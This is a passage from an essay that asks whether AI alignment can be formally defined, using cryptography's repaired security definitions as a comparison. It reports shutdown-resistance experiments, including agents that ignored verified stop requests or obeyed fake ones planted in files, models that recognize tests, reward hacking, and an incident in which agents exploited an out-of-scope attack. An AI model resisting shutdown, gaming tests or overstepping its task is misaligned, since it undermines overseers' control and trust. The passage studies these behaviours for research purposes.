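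Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted only immediate compliance, so a model that paused to save its work failed. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| Instructions to the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no mention of shutdown) | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
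| Shutdown takes precedence, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Solve the problems (shutdown comes only after the answers are in) | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The researchers concluded that the model's behavior came from ambiguity about which of two instructions to follow, and that this test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade Research, Schlatter's organization, wrote its own clearer instructions, which worked less well in its version of the test.

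A commenter objected that this was still the behaviour people had worried about, with the model avoiding shutdown because it would stop the model from reaching its goal. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning here, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow version of the worry, tied to the task in hand, but were not further evidence of a general tendency.

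The formal model required only unfinished work, not a survival drive, and Gemini complied perfectly once its work was done. The third reading is more plausible about the remedy. Soares and colleagues needed a compensating utility term of exactly the right size, whereas here a few sentences changed what the model was trying to do, because much of a language model's goal is in its instructions. Changing the instructions helps only with goals that come from them, though, and neither experiment tested goals a model might have picked up in training.

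### Shutdown tests as criteria

Both experiments used one artificial task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found a way to turn almost any record of an AI agent's work into a test. They cut the record off at some point, insert a shutdown request and see what the agent does next. The agent can check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models, six kinds of request and 150 tasks or recorded sessions. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests built from one set of programming tasks, 3.6% of those built from another, and 1.4% of those built from real developers' conversations. Some agents kept working even after confirming the signature. When Kimi K3 was warned that its budget was nearly gone and told to stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

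Biyani and colleagues also tried requests without signatures, and fake requests hidden in files that the agents read as part of their work. These are the results for the second set of tasks:

| Model | Ignored a request it could verify | Ignored a request it could not verify | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
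| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

A test that only counted how often agents stop would rank Gemini 3.1 Pro well above Qwen. But anyone who can insert a line into a file can usually stop Gemini, and that isn't what an operator means by control. As with the earlier criteria, an agent can therefore meet "stops when told" without having the intended property.

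Inserting a request into a record directly tests Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, but not vigilance. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown, which is the same failure as in Example 25. The test also records only the agent's decision to stop, so it would miss a subagent that kept running.

A model might also pass because it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose it recognizes 95% of tests and obeys every request in them, but ignores 20% of all other requests. Testers would measure a failure rate of 1%, while operators would face one of 20%. More realistic tests reduce this gap. If the model recognized only half of them, the measured rate would be 10%.

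Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 and 0.98 for tests built from the two sets of programming tasks. They averaged 0.79 for tests built from developers' conversations, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. This similarity is encouraging, but the judges were not the models under test, and a more capable model might detect clues that they missed.

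Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply with a shutdown message despite an advance instruction to do so, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the puzzle. Testers therefore cannot assume that their figures are too low, or correct them by a fixed amount. Training on the tests would make the figures even harder to interpret, because a model that stops whenever its operator asks would earn the same reward as one that stops whenever it detects a test.

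## How did cryptography repair its definitions, and does the comparison hold?

Cryptography is the main precedent for the view that alignment's definitions are only young. Cryptographers published precise definitions of security, other researchers found insecure systems that met them, and the definitions improved. Whether alignment's definitions can improve in the same way depends on how those repairs worked and what they relied on.

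Before 1982, cryptographers would devise a scheme, wait for somebody to break it, and then revise it. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, credits Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali with the better method of first defining what an encryption scheme should achieve, then building one and proving that it met the definition.

A definition of secrecy can seem reasonable and still allow insecure schemes. One candidate requires that attackers be unable to work out the secret key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends every message as plain text meets it. Another requires that attackers be unable to recover a whole message from its encrypted form, which a scheme can satisfy by encrypting only the second half of each message. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) relates both examples to real cases in which people proved that a scheme met such a definition and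 others later broke it.

### A game that defines secrecy

Goldwasser and Micali's definition, semantic security, requires that a ciphertext give an attacker no practical help in working out anything about the message except its length. They proved this equivalent to a condition that is easier to use, which takes the form of a game:

1. The attacker receives the public key, with which anyone can encrypt messages, and chooses two messages of equal length.
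2. A referee tosses a coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext.
3. The attacker guesses which message the referee picked.

Random guessing is right half the time, so cryptographers score the attacker on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty:

$$\text{advantage} = 2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1$$

A scheme meets the definition if no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible advantage. The definition limits the attacker's computing power but not its methods. It also excludes any scheme that encrypts a message the same way every time, because the attacker could encrypt both messages and see which result matched the ciphertext it was given.

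Taher Elgamal's scheme of 1985 meets the definition, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Suppose a council is selling a plot of land to the highest sealed bid, and Alice bids 6. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. (Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.)

| Step | Working | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| The council picks a secret number, 7, and publishes $2^7$ | 128 | 13 |
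| Alice picks a random number, 5, and computes $2^5$ | 32 | 9 |
| She computes a mask, $13^5$ | 371,293 | 4 |
| She multiplies her bid by the mask and sends the pair (9, 1) | 6 × 4 = 24 | 1 |
| A rival copies her pair, doubles the second number and sends (9, 2) | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| The council works out the mask for the rival's pair, $9^7$ | 4,782,969 | 4 |
| It looks for the bid that gives 2 when multiplied by the mask | 12 × 4 = 48 | 2 |

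The council reads the rival's bid as 12. The rival has outbid Alice by exactly double without learning what she bid.

The scheme still meets the definition if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds. This assumption says that nobody can feasibly tell a genuine mask from a random one, even knowing the public numbers 13 and 9. Suppose an attacker could win the secrecy game 60% of the time. We could then test a candidate mask by multiplying it by one of the attacker's two messages, chosen at random, and giving the attacker the result. If the mask is genuine, the attacker guesses correctly 60% of the time. If it is random, the ciphertext carries no information about the message, so the attacker is right only 50% of the time. By repeating the test enough times, we could tell genuine masks from random ones, which contradicts the assumption. Cryptographers call this common form of argument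 a reduction.

Doubling a bid does not help anyone win the game, so Alice's rival has not violated semantic security. The definition restricts only what an attacker can learn, so it does not rule out changing the message. The Onassis Foundation's *Using Symmetric Key Cryptography to Build Secure Channels* (2010) describes the same gap in two common ways of encrypting with a shared key. In both, an attacker can change the message by altering the ciphertext, without breaking the basic definition.

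### Attackers who can request decryptions

In the early 1990s cryptographers strengthened the game. The strongest version, called chosen-ciphertext security, also lets the attacker have any ciphertext decrypted except the one whose message it has to guess. The attacker now wins every time against ElGamal encryption. Suppose it chose the messages 3 and 6 and received the ciphertext (9, 1). It doubles the second number and asks for the decryption of (9, 2). The result is 12, which is twice the original message, so the message was 6.

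In 1991 Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor addressed alteration directly by defining non-malleability, which requires that seeing one ciphertext not help an attacker produce another whose message is related to the first one's. Cryptographers later proved that the two definitions are equivalent when the attacker can request decryptions in this way. This is mild evidence of convergence, since people who started from different concerns arrived at the same set of schemes.

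Some people considered an attacker who could get chosen ciphertexts decrypted contrived, because few systems decrypt messages for strangers. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers were in effect doing this. SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic, used RSA encryption and required each message to begin with particular bytes. An attacker can alter an RSA ciphertext much as they can an ElGamal one. Multiplying it by an encryption of $s$ gives an encryption of $s$ times the message. Some servers reported an error when the decrypted result did not begin with the right bytes. Each reply revealed whether that product fell within a certain range, and about a million replies were enough to recover the message. In the same year Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published an efficient variant of ElGamal that they could prove secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks.

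This is the kind of repair the immaturity reading requires. The stronger definition rules out the altered bid and every attack the weaker one ruled out, since an attacker who can request decryptions can also choose not to. The stronger definition also came about seven years before Bleichenbacher's attack. Goldreich uses chosen-ciphertext attacks to argue that researchers should take contrived counterexamples seriously, because what looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another. Armstrong's example of a robot that builds a legless helper is contrived in the same sense.

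### SSH: proof, attack and new model

Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers. It divides data into packets, encrypts each with a shared key, and attaches a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) found that SSH's encryption was insecure by the standards of theory, proposed small changes, and proved that the changed versions met strong definitions of privacy and integrity. In a draft internet standard (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2005), they wrote that the encryption in a program that adopted their changes would "provably resist" attacks including chosen-ciphertext attacks.

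In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, described an attack that also works on one of the versions with a proof:

1. Each packet begins with its own length, in encrypted form. The server has to decrypt the length to find out how much data to wait for, and it can check the tag only after all the data has arrived.
2. The attacker copies a block of ciphertext from elsewhere in the connection and sends it as the start of a new packet.
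3. The server decrypts the block, treats the first 32 bits as a length, and waits.
4. The attacker sends random data a little at a time until the server reports a bad tag. The amount of data reveals the 32 bits.

These are not yet the bits of the original message, because SSH usually combined each block of the message with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. But the attacker can undo that. If $c_{\text{old}}$ is the ciphertext block that came before the target originally, $c_{\text{new}}$ the one that comes before it now, and $p'$ what the server decrypted, the original text is

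$$p = p' \oplus c_{\text{new}} \oplus c_{\text{old}}$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The attacker has seen both ciphertext blocks and now knows the first 32 bits of $p'$.

OpenSSH, the leading SSH program, dropped the connection if a length looked unreasonable, so the attack recovered 32 bits only about once in 262,000 attempts. A simpler version recovered 14 bits about once in 16,000 attempts. These low success rates made the attack a poor way to steal passwords, but under the proof it should have been impossible.

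The 2002 proof was mathematically correct, but its model of the attacker did not distinguish between the ways decryption can fail. The model also left out how the amount of data the server waits for depends on something it has just decrypted. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, added both features and proved that SSH is secure in the new model when it uses a different method of encryption, counter mode.

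The cycle then repeated. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, 2016) extended the model and proved that three newer methods protected both secrecy and integrity. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) broke the integrity of two of them. Each side of an SSH connection numbers the packets it receives and includes the number when it checks the tag. An attacker can insert a meaningless message before encryption begins, which puts the receiver's count one ahead, and then delete the first encrypted packet. The counts then match again, so neither side notices the loss. The earlier proofs wrongly assumed that both counts started at zero when encryption began.

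Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) responded in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* with a model in which the attacker can set the counters. Of the eight methods they examined, only AES-GCM is secure no matter how much of the messages the attacker knows or controls. They also found a new attack on a method that the 2023 attack did not break.

So far, the definitions have improved without reaching an obvious end. Each attack exposed a general problem, first with data that arrives in pieces and then with counters that an attacker can shift, and researchers accounted for that problem in the next model. AES-GCM kept its secrecy and integrity in both the 2016 and 2026 analyses, so at least one design seems stable while the definitions around it change. But researchers have needed more than two decades to get this far, even though the protocol is small and its rules are public.

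### An impossibility proof that helped

Cryptographers have also had to abandon a definition because nothing could meet it. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it works as before but its code is unintelligible. The definition required that people learn nothing from the rewritten code that they couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet this requirement for every program.

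Their argument uses a pair of programs that contain the same two secret numbers, $a$ and $b$. Program $C$ outputs $b$ if its input is $a$, and 0 otherwise. Program $D$ takes another program as its input, runs it on $a$, and outputs 1 if the result is $b$. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed $C$ to $D$ and get 1. People who can only run the programs have no code for $C$ to feed to $D$, and they are very unlikely to guess $a$, so as far as they can tell, $C$ might always output 0. The code therefore always reveals something that running the programs does not.

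The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, such as one that computes $(x+1)^2$ and one that computes $x^2+2x+1$, nobody should be able to tell which of them a rewritten program came from. Cryptographers later found that this was enough to build many other cryptographic tools, including public-key encryption, even though it sounds almost useless.

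Building an obfuscator that met even the weaker goal took about two decades. Early candidates from 2013 onwards relied on a new kind of mathematical object. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) recounts that researchers refuted four versions of the assumption behind it, and their attacks also broke several obfuscation schemes. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction based on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for longer.

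Thornley uses the shutdown theorems in the same way, dropping the requirement that an agent's preferences be complete. It is not yet clear whether the remaining requirements are enough. Indistinguishability obfuscation proved useful because people could build other cryptographic tools from it, but an agent that meets Thornley's condition can still build a subagent that resists shutdown.

### The dispute over definitions

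Rogaway argues that cryptographers construct their definitions rather than discover them, so a definition can be wrong only in the sense of being less useful than another. In the late 1990s he helped adapt Goldwasser and Micali's definition to encryption with a shared key, and believed there was only one reasonable way to do it. He later came to prefer a different definition, which forbids the encryption algorithm from using its own randomness and requires the receiver to detect forgeries. An early definition of secure key distribution, which Rogaway wrote with Mihir Bellare, turned out to be too weak for some applications because it required the attacker's crucial query to come last. Rogaway suggests in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) that first attempts at complex definitions usually contain poor choices or outright bugs.

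If Rogaway is right, there was never one correct definition to find, so a series of failed definitions is weak evidence that a concept cannot be defined. But he judges definitions largely by how much interesting work they lead to, which is a poor guide to safety. His example of a very productive definition is zero knowledge, which concerns proving a statement without revealing anything else, yet he thought its traditional form had little effect on practice.

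Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes are much less impressed by the record. In *Another look at security definitions* (2013), they conclude that even elegant definitions "fail to take into account many types of attacks". One of their examples is the standard definition of security for digital signatures, from 1984, which requires that nobody be able to forge a person's signature on a new message. Suppose players in an online lottery sign their chosen numbers, and Alice's number wins. With some signature schemes that meet the definition, Bob can create a new key of his own under which Alice's signature on that number is also valid, and claim her prize. Nobody in 1984 had a reason to worry about people claiming someone else's signature as their own. In 2015, researchers found a similar flaw in a draft protocol for issuing website certificates that would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate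 for any site.

Sometimes a proof describes a system slightly different from the one in use. A 2009 proof for Bluetooth pairing treated each point that the devices exchange as a single object, but real devices checked only one of the point's two coordinates. Nine years later, two researchers showed that an attacker could use the unchecked coordinate to learn the shared key in a quarter of attempts. Mol and Tessaro (2012) found a more basic fault in a definition of authentication for simple devices such as electronic tags. Completely insecure protocols could meet the strongest version of the definition that existing lightweight protocols had achieved.

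Koblitz and Menezes also make a claim that resembles the strongest resistance reading. Attackers can extract secrets by measuring a device's timing, power use or radiation, and Koblitz and Menezes think it hopeless to look for a formal model that covers all such attacks. They recommend ad hoc countermeasures instead.

Goldreich's essay answers an earlier article that criticized security proofs. He argues that when a scheme with a proof fails because it met an inadequate definition, people should blame the definition, not the practice of proving security. He says precision matters more in cryptography than elsewhere because attackers act after the designer has finished and look for whatever the designer did not foresee. He adds that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and proofs.

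He defends proofs well in his reply, but he concedes much of what Koblitz and Menezes later said about definitions. They accept that a proof can rule out whole categories of attack and let testers concentrate on the rest. The two sides therefore agree that definitions leave things out, and differ mainly over how much to trust a proof in the meantime. Anyone who cites cryptography to support the immaturity reading should expect definitions to cover more and more attacks, but should not promise one that covers them all.

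### Who is the attacker?

A security definition lists what the attacker can see and do but does not restrict the attacker's strategy. When a counterexample appears, researchers can usually identify the missing ability, such as requesting decryptions or shifting a counter, and add it to the definition. Many counterexamples in alignment also rely on abilities that the definitions omitted, such as building subagents, tying a shutdown button to a coin toss, or manipulating overseers. Later definitions accounted for some of these abilities.

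Cryptographers also rely on something the attacker lacks, such as the secret number that lets the council read bids nobody else can. Alignment researchers have no general equivalent, because the possible adversary is the system they are building, and it may come to know everything its overseers know. An operator can sign shutdown requests with a secret key, as in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, but the key proves only who sent the request and does not make the agent comply.

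A more basic objection is that the training process is not an adversary. In a forum debate about whether computer security is a good model for alignment, one participant argued that training does not search for flaws in anyone's plan, and that large models often generalize sensibly from limited instructions. Another replied that the trained system may well search for flaws, so designers have to be careful about what they train. Both agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but they disagreed about how often training would produce one.

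Even without an adversary, training can reinforce the use of a loophole, such as hard-coding the answers a test expects. Worst-case definitions help against that too, but they may exclude useful systems because of failures that training hardly ever produces. Thorstad makes the same complaint about theorems that count every possible goal equally.

A recent forum proposal describes this uncertainty in terms of two possible worlds, an idea borrowed from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds that differ in how hard certain computational problems are. In one of his worlds, anyone who can check a solution efficiently can also find it efficiently, so cryptography is impossible. In another, Minicrypt, people can keep secrets but strangers cannot agree on a shared key in public. In Cryptomania they can do both. The proposal's two worlds for alignment are Adversaria and Basinland.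 In Adversaria, capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, and a partial solution may create a false sense of security. In Basinland, training that starts near good behaviour tends to bring a system the rest of the way, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one.

Impagliazzo's worlds differ by precise mathematical statements, so a single proof could rule one out. No comparable statement separates Adversaria from Basinland, and by the proposal's own account, its open questions may be too imprecise for any one answer to decide between them. The two worlds could also describe different systems, or the same system before and after it becomes able to recognize a test. The proposal is still useful because it shows that how good a definition must be depends on which world applies. In Basinland, a definition with known gaps might be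 good enough.

### Secrecy without human values

The definition of secrecy covers every pair of messages, so the referee in the secrecy game does not need to know which messages matter. A scheme that meets the definition protects a medical record and a shopping list equally well. Goldreich treats people's wish for privacy, and other people's wish to violate it, as axioms that cryptography does not investigate.

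Some alignment researchers have tried the same strategy of covering every case. Attainable utility preservation uses random goals, and Carey and Everitt's theorem about non-obstruction covers every change in what a vigilant human might want. But encryption can hide every message at once because the intended reader has a key that reverses it. An AI system cannot respect every conceivable preference and still do anything, since somebody could object to any action. It has to treat some effects as more important than others, and choosing which ones usually brings human values back into the definition.

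Cryptography also has this problem to some extent. The lottery showed that people wanted something from signatures that they had not thought to ask for. Rogaway gives the example of electronic voting, where voters should perhaps be unable to prove how they voted, so that nobody can coerce them. Deciding whether to require this takes a judgement about elections, but testing a protocol against the requirement then takes no further knowledge of what people value. The comparison therefore works best for conditions that testers can also check without such knowledge, such as obedience to a shutdown request or Thornley's rule about trajectory lengths. It works much less well for vigilance, which depends on whether the human would be better off if the agent stopped.

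### Hard problems and weak assumptions

The proof for ElGamal encryption bases confidence in a complicated system on confidence that a simple problem is hard. Mathematicians with no interest in sealed bids have tried and failed to solve that problem, and each failure is some evidence that every scheme relying on it is secure. Goldreich insists that assumptions should be simpler than the claims they support, so that people can judge them more reliably.

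Proofs about alignment also rest on assumptions, but mostly about a particular robot and a particular overseer. The off-switch game requires the robot's prior to be right, and Carey and Everitt's theorem requires the human to be vigilant. Evidence that one warehouse manager is attentive is weak evidence that another is, so confidence in these assumptions does not build up as it does around a shared mathematical problem. Nayebi's undecidability result does use a reduction to a famous problem, but it proves that no general method of verification can exist, not that any system is safe.

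Cryptographers sometimes fall short of their own standard. Koblitz and Menezes quote a warning from Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai that researchers may end up assuming that the scheme itself is secure. Carey and Everitt's algorithm has a similar weakness, since its constraints restate the definition. To meet the cryptographers' standard, someone would need to prove that if a training method produced an unsafe system, some simple and widely tested claim about learning would be false. None of the proposals in the record includes such a proof.

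### Putting safe parts together

Combining two secure components can produce an insecure system. For years people assumed they could keep a message both private and authentic by applying one method for each. According to Rogaway, some ways of combining the two fail, but nobody could prove this until around 2000, when researchers first defined what the combination should achieve. Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency released its own combined scheme, and Rogaway broke it in less than a day. He attributed this to understanding the definition and claimed no special talent for attacks.

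Around the same time, cryptographers developed general frameworks in which a protocol counts as secure if it is at least as secure as an ideal version of itself, and remains so when used as part of a larger system. In 2004 Rogaway called this probably the most important work on definitions in cryptography at the time. But he found the results long and hard to understand, and doubted that they captured everything people wanted from each task.

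Subagents pose the same problem for alignment, because an agent that meets a criterion may build another that does not. A cryptographic protocol has a fixed list of participants, but an agent can add new ones, as Armstrong's robot did when it built a subagent out of spare parts. Still, cryptography had precise definitions for nearly twenty years before it had a general account of composition, so we would expect a young field like alignment to lack one.

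### Learning from attacks in use

Researchers found the SSH attacks by studying a protocol already running on millions of computers, and they had time to warn people. Bäumer and colleagues told 33 suppliers of SSH software about their attack in October and November 2023 and published it in December. Twenty-eight of the suppliers had released a fix by the following February. But repairs spread slowly. In late 2015, more than six years after the 2009 attack, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found over a million servers still open to it or a variant.

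Alignment researchers can learn from mistakes in a similar way while the systems are weak enough to control. Shutdown tests on language models have already produced surprises, and most counterexamples to alignment definitions, like the altered bid, needed no working system. Learning from mistakes becomes harder with more capable systems. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, whereas a flawed version of SSH runs the same code during a security audit as it does in service. A flaw in SSH can let someone steal messages, which can't be undone, but it doesn't stop the owner from installing the fix. An AI system that has learned to avoid shutdown might stop its owner from fixing it.

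## What are the arguments that alignment resists formal definition?

Philosophers, like cryptographers, have spent decades repairing definitions, but no definition of knowledge they have produced since 1963 has won wide acceptance. Someone who thinks alignment is more like knowledge than like secrecy has to explain why repairs to its definition fail, and a list of past failures doesn't explain that. Four arguments could, based on the complexity of human values, the power of search, the variety of what people want and the limits of computation.

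### Repairs that bring human values back

The value-dependence argument has four premises:

1. Whether an effect is harmful depends on what people value, and people value a great many things.
2. A criterion that does not mention human values will therefore treat some harmful effects like harmless ones, and either permit both or forbid both.
3. Designers can correct such a mistake only by adding information about which effects matter.
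4. The mistakes run out only when the criterion contains about as much information as a full statement of human values.

If all of this is true, a criterion is either wrong somewhere or as hard to state as the values themselves. Much of the record of past attempts supports premises 2 and 3. For example, a penalty on the mass of chemical waste favoured a smaller mass of a toxic by-product over a larger mass of oxygen. Carey and Everitt dealt with harmful manipulation by writing the human's true utility function into their conditions.

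Premise 4 is less secure, because a designer may need to know only roughly what people value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms and earns a reward of 1 for each. Suppose its owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. The reward ignores these differences, but the robot never prefers a worse combination to a better one, since the attic and bedroom together are worth more than the kitchen. If the kitchen were worth 3, the robot would still prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, to cleaning the kitchen alone. So the designer needs to know only that no room matters more to the owner than the other two combined.

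This tolerance shrinks as the number of considerations grows. In a house with 101 rooms, the same reward is safe only if the 51 least valuable rooms are together worth at least as much as the 50 most valuable. If each of the 51 is worth 1, the other 50 can average at most 1.02. Rough knowledge may therefore be enough for an agent with a small job, but an agent whose actions affect most of what people care about might need nearly the precision that premise 4 describes.

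Another reply is that the intended property may be something other than harmlessness. Obedience to a shutdown request and Thornley's condition on trajectory lengths do not depend on what anyone values. The argument therefore supports the modest resistance reading, that adequate definitions are value-laden, for properties such as benefit and harmlessness but not for obedience. It does not support the strongest reading, because a definition that mentions human values is still a definition.

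### An agent that searches for the gaps

A small gap between a criterion and its intended property can matter much more when an agent searches for high-scoring plans than when it picks a plan by chance. Suppose that one plan in a million meets the criterion but does harm, and that every such plan scores higher than the harmless ones. An agent that picks the best of 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of picking a harmful one, while an agent that picks the best of ten million is almost certain to.

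This is a simple example of the optimization argument. Its premises are that the criterion and the intention disagree about some plans, that some of these plans score higher on the criterion than any plan on which the two agree, and that a capable agent searches well enough to find them. If these premises hold, only a criterion that matches the intention exactly is safe.

Closing gaps in a definition one at a time may not help much, because of a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the nearest unblocked strategy. If designers forbid an agent's highest-scoring plan, it will often choose the most similar plan they have not forbidden, because whatever made the first plan score well is probably true of similar plans too. For example, an agent whose goal is to make people feel happy might give them heroin, and switch to another opioid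 when its designers ban heroin.

Skalse and colleagues proved a related theorem about reward functions. They compare a true reward, which reflects what people want, with a proxy that developers use in its place. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

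$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

In words, a change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Here is a robot that can clean one room a day:

| Policy | True value per day | Proxy value per day |
|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the bedroom | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen with probability 0.6, otherwise stay idle | 1.2 | 0.6 |

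If the robot has to do the same thing every day, the rewards are unhackable. The proxy gives the kitchen and the bedroom the same reward, but it never reverses the owner's ranking of two policies. Once the robot can act at random, the proxy reward is higher for the bedroom than for an occasional visit to the kitchen, but the owner would prefer the kitchen visits.

The general theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a policy together with every small variation on it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This follows because $J$ is linear in the frequencies $F^\pi$. Unless two nonconstant linear functions increase in the same direction, one rises while the other falls along some direction, and a small variation can move the policy that way. The theorem still applies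 if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this result fails in one case, when the visit frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line. It also proves a counterpart of the main theorem for agents that have the right reward but plan with a faulty model of the world. On large policy sets, such an agent will rank some pair of policies wrongly unless its model gives the same ranking as the real world or no ranking at all. Designers who can tolerate small errors can still avoid larger ones by limiting how far ahead the agent plans.

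The best reply to the optimization argument is that hackable rewards need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, mainly because it is symmetric. A proxy can count as hackable because of a policy that scores badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, such as solving climate change instead of washing the dishes, but a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find that policy in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a better one would separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, the best one under its proxy and a reference policy, and proves that the proxy and the true reward are unhackable on that pair. Designers can also limit the plans an agent considers,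 as Skalse and colleagues recommend, though this will probably make the agent less useful.

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. But Großmann cites a 2026 investigation by the evaluator METR into an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents recognized that the attack was unintended and carried on. One of them noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same. One incident can't show how common this behavior is, but it shows that an agent can recognize the gap between its task and its developers' intentions and exploit it anyway.

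If every gap is dangerous, a safe reward has to rank policies exactly as human values do. This again supports the modest resistance reading, with a proof for the largest policy sets. But the theorem does not show that nobody could write such a reward. It also covers only rewards, so the optimization argument remains informal for conditions such as obedience, which an agent either meets or does not.

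### A target that varies and moves

Both of these arguments assume there is something definite for a criterion to match. Großmann denies this, and begins with what a testable definition would need. People often call a system misaligned because it led to something bad. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and Transformers later did severe harm. Judging by the outcome would make that AI misaligned, even if it did what everyone involved wanted at the time. People can describe almost any harm as unintended after the fact, so Großmann wants to judge alignment as courts judge negligence, by what people knew and intended beforehand.

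That requires a target that somebody has fixed in advance, and the rest of the argument is that human values do not supply one:

1. Instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values are all possible targets, and they conflict, both between people and within one person.
2. Even for a chosen target, designers have to infer what people want from incomplete evidence and predict what an action will lead to.
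3. The target changes over time.
4. AI systems cause some of the change.

Großmann illustrates premise 1 with attempts to remove bias from language software. One well-known method removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so its designers had to decide which associations were harmful stereotypes. Simple disagreement can also leave a single objective with nothing to match. Suppose Ann, Bill and Cara share a robot that can clean one room:

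| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Kitchen | Bedroom | Attic |
| Bill | Bedroom | Attic | Kitchen |
| Cara | Attic | Kitchen | Bedroom |

Suppose that, of three people, two prefer the kitchen to the bedroom, two prefer the bedroom to the attic, and two prefer the attic to the kitchen. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to score the kitchen above itself. Großmann cites Peter Eckersley, who used impossibility results from voting theory to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

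For premise 2, Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company optimize a protein interaction. The work looks harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction, and then the same skill could help someone build a weapon. On a cautious view, whether the help was aligned depends on facts that nobody had.

Großmann calls premise 4 performative target shift. Suppose 40% of a company's staff approve of an AI that makes decisions without asking them. After a year of this, people are used to it and approval has risen to 60%. The AI went against the majority by the original values, but did what most people want by the new ones. If a criterion uses the new values, an AI can meet it by changing people instead of serving them, but if it uses the old ones, the AI has to follow opinions that people no longer hold.

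One can accept all four premises and still define alignment relative to a target. Speed limits differ from road to road, councils change them, and drivers lobby councils, yet "exceeding the speed limit" has an exact meaning on a given road and day. Similarly, a definition can take a target $T$ as an input and state when a system meets it. Someone still has to choose $T$ and decide how far the system may influence it. Those questions are partly political, and people in different places may answer them differently without making the definition less exact.

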